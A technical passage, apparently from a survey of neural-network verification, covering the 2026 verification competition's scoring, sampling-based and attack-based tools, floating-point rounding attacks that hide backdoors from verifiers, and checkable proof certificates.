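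Oliva's gains came mainly on properties that turned out to be false. This is expected, because a proof must settle every sub-problem, and visiting them in a different order makes little difference if the rule for choosing splits, and therefore the search tree, stays the same. Better bounds, better splits and cutting planes can shorten proofs because they make the tree smaller.

Kaulen, König and Hoos instead try to stop runs early when they are unlikely to finish in time. At regular checkpoints, a statistical model predicts whether the verifier will finish before the time limit. Its inputs include the number of undecided ReLUs, the lowest margin an attack has found, the current bounds, and the share of branches already proved. If the predicted probability that the run will not finish is high enough, the program stops it and records the result as "unknown".

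Stopping runs that were predicted to find no answer reduced the total running time by 64% on average, while the verifiers settled about as many problems as before. A wrong prediction can stop a run that would have found an answer, but it cannot produce a false proof. The user can require more confidence, for example 99%, before the program stops a run. The method frees computing time for other properties, but it does not make the hard ones easier to prove.

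### What a timed-out search has established

A search that runs out of time has still proved that the sub-problems it closed contain no counterexample. The lowest bound among the open sub-problems is a valid lower bound on the margin, but it is not positive, so it does not establish whether a counterexample exists. If the verifier saves the open sub-problems, it can resume the search later.

But the share of the region the verifier has covered is weak evidence of whether the property is true. In the worked example, proving node 2 covers all x from −10 to 6, which is 80% of the region. A verifier that stopped there would have made the same progress on network A, which is robust, as on network B, which is not.

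The same thing happened in practice with one of the 60 selected properties. α,β-CROWN reached its time limit without an answer, while Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds. It would have been wrong to take the long, unsuccessful search as a sign of robustness. We also can't assume that the 21 properties no tool settled are mostly true or mostly false.

How researchers count timeouts can therefore change their results. Certified accuracy counts them as failures, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on identifying the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour, leaves them out of its robustness statistics. About 1% of its CIFAR-10 checks timed out at a limit of 45 seconds, so leaving them out made little difference. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, excluding timeouts would raise the share of images proved robust from 60.28% to 70.36%, although the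 number of images proved robust would stay the same.

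## What search without exhaustive proof achieved in the 2026 verification competition

Two of the thirteen tools in the 2026 verification competition never split a region into sub-problems. SobolBox samples inputs and uses the outputs to judge whether the property holds. SuperSimple runs an attack and then calculates bounds for the whole region. Complete verifiers worked on the same properties, so we can check many of these two tools' answers.

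### How the competition scores an answer

For each property, a tool can report that the property holds, report a violation, or give no answer. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct report of either kind earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. One mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so a tool that has found no counterexample gains on average by answering "holds" if its chance of being right is above 15/16 (about 94%). The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and a tool with a negative total gets 0.

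For most of these properties, nobody knows in advance whether they hold, so a tool that reports a violation must prove it with a counterexample. The organisers run the network on the counterexample themselves and ignore the output that the tool recorded.

They apply this rule strictly. A new tool called Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer, David Shriver, partly blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, Agate received 661 penalties, although 662 of the 1,080 properties are false. Most of its reports that a property was false were probably correct, but they lacked valid counterexamples.

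A tool that reports "holds" does not have to supply any evidence. The organisers penalise the answer only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If none does, a false claim earns the same 10 points as a proven one. For future competitions, the organisers want to explore using known answers where they exist and, in the longer term, to require proofs.

### SobolBox: judging from the outputs it has seen

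Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar developed SobolBox. Das (2025) had already used sampling and local optimisation to estimate a network's output ranges in another tool, BoxRL-NNV. SobolBox works in three stages:

1. It runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which covers the region more evenly than random points do. If one of them violates the property, it reports a counterexample.
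2. It starts from the points with the most extreme outputs and uses optimisation to push those outputs further. It also searches around the resulting points for counterexamples.
3. It records the lowest and highest value it has found for each output. If no combination of values within these ranges would violate the property, it reports that the property holds.

SobolBox's ranges can be too narrow, unlike an incomplete verifier's, because they include only the values it has found. On the ten-input version of network B, for example, it would almost certainly compute a margin of 1 at every point it tested and wrongly report that the property holds. Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

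SobolBox also treats each output separately, which makes it more cautious. Suppose one score is always exactly 1 above another, with the first ranging from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The ranges overlap, so SobolBox cannot rule out that the second score is higher, and it answers "unknown". This may explain why it did not answer "holds" for 24 of the 139 true properties of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

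The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 "holds" answers and 355 counterexamples:

| Benchmark | Network inputs | "Holds" answers credited | Counterexamples credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 | 42 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generation | 5 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
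| Six other benchmarks | 2–5,376 | 0 | 273 | 0 |

### The two penalties

In the image-generation benchmark, one part of the network draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another part estimates the distance from the picture. The inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that vary the scene. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance.

There are 21 such properties. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found counterexamples to 12, and SobolBox found counterexamples to 10. SobolBox received credit for answering "holds" on the nine properties without a known counterexample, so its two penalties must be for the two false properties it missed.

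SobolBox probably reported that both hold. The published table of individual results marks a penalty with a cross but does not show the answer given, so SobolBox may instead have returned invalid counterexamples. This seems less likely, because it tests candidate counterexamples on the network and the organisers accepted 355 of its other counterexamples.

The penalties reduced SobolBox's 190 points to −110, so it scored 0 on this benchmark. If it had reported only its counterexamples, it would have scored 50. Over the whole competition, however, its unsound "holds" answers raised its score from about 277 points to 451.

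### Why a good record is not a proof

If both penalties were for false "holds" answers, 204 of SobolBox's 206 "holds" answers were right, or 99%. But we know this only because other tools did the harder work of proving or refuting the properties. Complete verifiers proved at least 203 of the 204, and without the other tools' counterexamples, the two wrong answers would have earned 10 points each.

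The 99% also depends on which properties SobolBox was tested on. On the taxiing controller, 59 of the 60 properties are true, so a program that always answered "holds" would have been 98% accurate. On the image-generation benchmark, where more than half of the properties are false, two of SobolBox's eleven "holds" answers were probably wrong. We therefore cannot assume that its answer about a new network has a 99% chance of being right.

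In addition, all but one of the 204 answers concern networks with at most five inputs. A large sample can cover a region with so few dimensions fairly well. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found only 203 of the 662 counterexamples and gave no answer on the other 877 properties. If it had answered "holds" on all 877, it would have been wrong on 459 of them.

Sampling was slower than exhaustive proof on ACAS Xu. SobolBox, the sampling tool, took 65 to 69 seconds on each of the first 45 problems, while PyRAT proved each of them in less than 3 seconds. The two tools ran on different machines of equal cost, and PyRAT's had a graphics processor.

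### SuperSimple: an attack and bounds without splitting

Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple to show how many of the competition's problems basic methods can solve. It first runs a PGD attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, SuperSimple calculates CROWN bounds for the whole region, and if these are inconclusive, it optimises the slopes.

Its "holds" answers, unlike SobolBox's, rest on bounds that are meant to include every possible output. It received 14 penalties, all on the logic puzzles of SAT ReLU. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the penalties.

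The table compares SuperSimple with the best result of any tool on five benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Benchmark | Properties | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: best tool | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
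| ACAS Xu | 186 | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 39 | 0 | 139 |

On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as any other tool, most of them in about a second. On TinyImageNet, it missed at least four. It proved nothing on either benchmark.

The lack of proofs is partly because the α,β-CROWN team, when selecting the images, removed those that plain CROWN bounds could prove. This left SuperSimple with only its optimised bounds to try. Bounds without splitting can work well elsewhere. On the malware classifiers, for example, SuperSimple proved all but one of the true properties.

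The choice of images may also have made the attack look more effective. The team kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound verifiers. It probably used an attack to identify these images, and adversarial examples that one attack has found are likely to be easy for another to find.

### What PGD's failures meant on ordinary networks

The sentence classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 properties. PGD found a counterexample to every false property, and the 418 properties on which it failed are all true. The same happened on the malware classifiers. Treating a failed attack as proof of robustness would have led to no mistakes on either benchmark.

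On ACAS Xu, the same rule would have given nine wrong answers, because PGD failed on 148 properties and nine of them have counterexamples. SobolBox missed only five counterexamples, so its broader search worked better than PGD on these five-input networks, although it did far worse on networks with 30 inputs.

The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret. PGD found no counterexample for 167 properties, of which α,β-CROWN proved 127 and left 40 undecided. PGD missed nothing if all 40 are true, but it missed more than half of the counterexamples if all 40 are false. PGD matched the best tool, but that tool may have missed the same counterexamples, so the match does not show which case is closer to the truth.

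These results support using attacks on ordinary networks. PGD is quick and found most of the counterexamples that any tool could find. But its success rate on the sentence classifiers does not carry over to other networks, since it failed on the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench.

### The vision transformers: 200 reported proofs and no way to check them

The vision-transformer benchmark had no known counterexamples to check a tool's answers against. Its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, had removed every image on which PGD succeeded within 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal whether a verifier is unsound.

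ACT, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of New South Wales, received full marks for reporting that all 200 properties hold. α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20, so ACT's report is the only evidence of a proof for up to 77 of the properties.

ACT may simply have a better method for these networks. It also has a built-in error check, which runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the outputs with the calculated bounds. An output outside the bounds would reveal an error, but the check can miss errors that affect only unsampled inputs.

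ACT's results on other benchmarks do not answer the question. It received three penalties on ACAS Xu for properties that other tools proved, so it must have reported violations there without valid counterexamples. Its other seven penalties were for false properties of a handwritten-digit classifier. The published results do not show whether ACT reported that these properties hold or returned invalid counterexamples.

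Marabou's invalid proofs about vision transformers in 2023 show that a tool can get full marks on such a benchmark even when its proofs are invalid. They are not evidence that ACT is wrong, since Marabou is a different program.

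## Networks built to deceive verifiers: rounding, deployment and checkable proofs

A proof that a network is robust usually concerns real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly but rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back down to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0 instead of 1. Double precision keeps 53 digits, so it gets this sum right and fails at 2⁵³ instead. The order of the operations matters too:

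| Calculation | Exact result | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network's margin at every input is (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ − 0.5. In exact arithmetic the margin is always 0.5, so the network is robust, and a verifier could correctly prove this. A computer that works from left to right in single precision gets −0.5, so the running program misclassifies every input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce numbers like these, but someone who supplies a network can include them deliberately.

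### When the verifier loses a term

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding to deceive Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The verifier's mixed-integer encoding describes a ReLU network exactly, but its solver uses floating-point arithmetic.

The deception relies on large numbers that cancel, leaving a small term that controls the network's behaviour. If rounding removes this term from the verifier's calculation but not from the network's, the verifier analyses a different, harmless network. In the last row of the table, for example, a solver that adds first gets 0, while a network that subtracts first gets 1.

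Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this method to give any network a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. The verifier missed the backdoor completely. The simplest version is easy to spot by inspecting the network, but they also found ways to disguise it.

As a simple defence, the attack's designers suggest changing all the weights very slightly before verification. The attack relies on large numbers cancelling precisely, and even a tiny change upsets the cancellation. But the defence works only against this attack, and the designers expect that others exist.

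### Ordinary networks and ordinary images

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used ordinary trained networks with nothing hidden in them. They searched for inputs where a complete verifier's claim of robustness was false for the running network. Such inputs exist because the verifier and the network make different rounding errors, which can change the answer when the lowest margin in the region is almost zero. Zombori and colleagues could cause large errors in the verifier because they designed the network, whereas Jia and Rinard had to look for borderline cases.

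Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied both situations with one incomplete verifier, which certifies an image if the margin exceeds L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Its developers had formally verified it, and it calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. L also tends to overstate how fast the margin can change, which might have left enough room for the network's rounding errors.

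Murray searched near the boundaries between classes and collected 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers. The perturbation regions were tiny, with ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values of ε, from 0.141 to 0.3 in straight-line distance, the search found no false certificate for any test image.

Murray then changed the networks' weights. In the MNIST network, every neuron in the last hidden layer gained an extra 1,000,000, and the output layer subtracted the effect again. Near one million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart, so the network loses much of the fine detail in its calculations. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the certifier's results stayed nearly the same. This time the search found false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual ε:

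| Network | Constant added | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because Murray searched for counterexamples with PGD, which can miss some. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so a user who tested it on ordinary images would probably notice nothing wrong.

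### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds contain the output that the network would produce in exact arithmetic. It has practical soundness if they contain the output that the deployed network produces, given the precision and order of operations of the computer it runs on. Verifiers that use interval arithmetic can achieve theoretical soundness by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

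Szász and colleagues prove that this does not give practical soundness. For example, in the sum with 2²⁴, a verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 0, adds 1, and reports the range [1, 1], which is correct in exact arithmetic. If the deployed network adds first in single precision, it gets 0, which is outside that range.

A network can also use such a sum to detect where it is running. Since (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single, the sum can switch the network between two behaviours. Szász and colleagues built an MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at another. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.11% comes from switching to wrong answers, not just from noise. They also built networks that respond to the order of operations instead of the precision.

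All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks missed the hidden behaviour in two of the constructions, so comparing the verifiers' answers would not have exposed the mistake.

Practical soundness also takes much more computation. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and rounding can make the results differ. A computer uses only a few of these ways, but verification requires knowing which ones. On a graphics processor, the order can change between runs, so the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

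### Controlling the arithmetic

As a remedy, Szász and colleagues propose specifying the deployment environment and verifying the network for it. The specification would have to include the precision and the order of operations, and so in practice the hardware and software too. The proof would no longer apply if the user moved the network to a different processor, or if a software update changed the order of its additions. Manino and colleagues work on a related approach, in which the verifier analyses the code that implements the network, including its floating-point operations, instead of an idealised mathematical description.

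Fixed-point arithmetic avoids some of these difficulties. The computer stores each value as a whole number of small units, such as 1/256, and calculates with integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order of the additions does not matter. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the verifier can include the rounding rule in its description of the network. Mistry, Saha and Biswas do this in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, using a mixed-integer program that reproduces the network's integer arithmetic bit by bit. Such a proof applies to the fixed-point network, not to the floating-point network it was converted from.

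A third option is to keep floating-point arithmetic and allow for the largest error it could cause. Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere in the perturbation region, and requires the margin to be large enough to cover both this movement and L·ε. It rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false, and it takes only milliseconds per image. The extra requirement eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10. Murray also tested GPUPoly, an existing verifier that allows for floating-point errors. In single precision, its allowance for rounding was so large that it lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

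### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. The verification competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct.

Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the allowed inputs run from 0 to 1, and an output of 1.00005 or more violates the property. The property holds, because the output never exceeds 1. But if the organisers accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the limits, an input of 1.0001 counts as a counterexample. The tolerance enlarges the perturbation region, so one tool could prove the property on the original region while another finds a counterexample in the enlarged one.

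In 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and classified the result:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points and also refutes any tool that reported a proof.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise other tools.

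In the example, x = 1.0001 is now rejected as a counterexample because it lies outside the allowed inputs. A tool that submitted x = 1 would still earn full points, even though the property holds, because the output of 1 is within 0.0001 of a violation. A tool that proved the property would also earn full points, so some wrong answers near the limit are still rewarded but no longer count against a valid proof.

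Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference program rounds too, so another computer might classify the same counterexample differently. Specifying which software to use makes the competition's results reproducible, and the remedy of Szász and colleagues would do much the same for a deployed network.

### A record that another program can check

A verifier that proves robustness can record why it closed each leaf of its search tree, so that a much simpler program can check the reasons. This protects users against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier.

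For a leaf with linear constraints, the reason can be a list of multipliers, like the β values in α,β-CROWN. Network A from the worked example has a leaf where x lies between 7 and 8 and the margin is 1 − 0.9(8 − x). A counterexample there would have to satisfy both of these inequalities:

0.9(8 − x) − 1 ≥ 0  and  x − 7 ≥ 0

Multiply the first by 1 and the second by 0.9, then add them. The x terms cancel, leaving −0.1 ≥ 0, which is false. No x can therefore satisfy both inequalities, and the leaf contains no counterexample. The complete record for network A has four leaves:

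| Values of x | What a counterexample would need | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 6 | −1 ≥ 0 | 1 | −1 ≥ 0 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.9(x − 6) − 1 ≥ 0 and 7 − x ≥ 0 | 1 and 0.9 | −0.1 ≥ 0 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.9(8 − x) − 1 ≥ 0 and x − 7 ≥ 0 | 1 and 0.9 | −0.1 ≥ 0 |
| 8 to 10 | −1 ≥ 0 | 1 | −1 ≥ 0 |

The checker has to confirm that the leaves cover the whole region, that each leaf uses the right formula for the margin, and that each sum is impossible. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers.

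Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of such inequalities has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that with d variables, d + 1 inequalities are always enough, so the leaves of network A need at most two. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows only in proportion to the amount of data in the inequalities and multipliers. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding cannot affect the result.

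### The first proofs from a neural network verifier

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such records to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The main difficulty was that Marabou tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a search. Storing a reason for every step would take too much memory, and most steps turn out not to matter for the final proof. Marabou instead keeps one list of multipliers to justify each variable's current lower bound and another to justify its upper bound, and updates them as the bounds change.

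Some steps depend on the shape of the ReLU and do not follow from the linear equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's output cannot exceed 5, its input cannot exceed 5 either. Marabou records such a step as a separate lemma, and the checker compares it with a list of permitted rules.

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 properties hold, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The proof checker rejected only 77 leaves, in 16 of the proofs. Isac and colleagues gave these leaves to cvc5, a slower solver that uses exact arithmetic, which settled each one in less than 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although its recorded proofs of those leaves were wrong. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them was usually much faster than finding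 them.

The experiment also shows how to combine the two kinds of solver. Exact solvers are too slow to verify a whole ACAS Xu network, but they are practical for the few leaves where a faster verifier has made a numerical mistake.

### Shorter records and a larger checker

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a proof format for any verifier that splits on ReLUs. A proof records only which ReLUs are on and off at each leaf, without any multipliers. The checker first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree. For each leaf, it then builds the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues and uses Gurobi to check whether a counterexample exists.

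This makes the records short and easy to produce. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT needed only small changes to write them. The checker has about 800 lines of code, while each verifier has about 20,000. But the checker must do much more work than a program that only multiplies and adds, since many ReLUs may still be undecided at a leaf.

Duong and colleagues tested 400 true properties of 16 image classifiers, with 64 to 3,920 neurons each. NeuralSAT and the new checker found and checked proofs for 363 of them within 1,000 seconds each. Marabou and its checker did so for 70. On the convolutional networks alone, NeuralSAT and the new checker finished 177 properties, and Marabou and its checker finished 1.

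α,β-CROWN's proofs had 230 leaves on average, and NeuralSAT's had 95. NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check, with an average of 601 undecided ReLUs compared with 414. A verifier could therefore make its proofs easier to check by splitting further than its own search requires. Users could reserve this extra work for the final version of a network.

The checker's weak point is its reliance on Gurobi. It accepts a leaf whenever Gurobi reports that the leaf has no solution. Gurobi may also have contributed to Marabou's false proofs of 2023. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against solver errors.

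### Verifying the checker

Marabou's original checker is also imperfect, because it is part of the Marabou software and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reliability of a checked result depends on the checker.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker written in Imandra, a system that can both run a program and prove theorems about it. The paper proves that if the checker accepts a tree, the equations and constraints at its root have no solution. The proof has the same structure as the earlier argument for branch and bound, but uses Farkas' lemma for the leaves. The checker also uses exact arithmetic.

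It accepted all 456 proofs in their tests, which came from one network with 137 ReLUs and another with 32. The table gives the average times in seconds:

| Task | Marabou finds the proof | Original checker | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting vehicle collisions | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The verified checker was much slower than the original and took more than four times as long as the verifier. Desmartin and colleagues included only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes. They also had to turn off the ReLU rules that help Marabou with larger problems, because they had not yet proved that the checker handles these rules correctly.

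Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Picid*, took a different route to larger networks. Their verifier, also called Picid, combines Marabou with a solver for logic puzzles and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several existing programs can check. They used the checker Carcara, which nobody has formally verified but which calculates with as many digits as it needs. Working on one processor core, Picid gave these results:

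| Benchmark | Properties reported to hold | Average time to verify | Average time to check | Valid proofs | Proofs with gaps | Invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 256 s | 173 s | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control networks) | 9 | 90 s | 80 s | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 249 | 19 s | 50 s | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | 212 | 58 s | 9 s | 204 | 0 | 0 |

The average times cover only the properties that all the methods in the comparison solved. Picid produced no proof for properties it settled during preprocessing, and some checks ran out of time or memory.

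Picid leaves a gap in the proof when it detects that its multipliers do not work at some leaf. It wrongly reported that one property held, and Marabou found a counterexample. Picid's proof of that property had gaps in the parts of the search where the mistake could have occurred, so a user who required complete proofs would have rejected the wrong answer without needing Marabou's counterexample.

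These guarantees still make verification much slower. Picid settled 139 of 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 90 minutes each, whereas the best tools in the 2026 competition, which had graphics processors, settled every ACAS Xu problem within two minutes. Proofs can also be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a record of the whole search can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Removing unneeded steps made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88% in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

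### What checking catches and what it misses

Proof checking can catch errors that tests of a verifier miss. A verifier that discarded a third of its new sub-problems could pass SoundnessBench, but a proof checker would reject its proof if even one leaf were missing. The checker would also reject a leaf that the verifier had closed because of a rounding error, as long as the checker's arithmetic was reliable.

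The checker can catch the average-pooling bug if it works out the pooling layer's equations from the network file itself, but if it takes them from the verifier, it checks a valid proof about the wrong network. The theorem of Desmartin and colleagues starts from the equations, so it does not cover how they are derived from the network file. The proofs of Isac, Barrett and colleagues start after Marabou has simplified the problem, so checking them would not reveal an error in that simplification.

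Even a perfect proof checker would not solve the problem that Szász and colleagues describe. For the network with margin (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ − 0.5, it would correctly confirm that the margin is 0.5 in exact arithmetic, but the network would still fail in single precision. To rule out this failure, the proof would also have to describe the arithmetic used in deployment.

Recent projects connect more of these steps, but each still leaves some of them unverified. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a system for defining, running and verifying neural networks in the theorem prover Lean. It checks certificates from outside tools against Lean's own definition of the network but does not verify the fast low-level code that does the calculations. Vehicle, the subject of *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), lets engineers use a verified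 property of a network in a larger proof about a system such as a vehicle that the network steers. In its Imandra version, the larger proof takes the verifier's result as an axiom, and importing a checkable proof instead is future work. Murray used the theorem prover Rocq to check the mathematics behind the floating-point certifier, but the certificates come from a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified.
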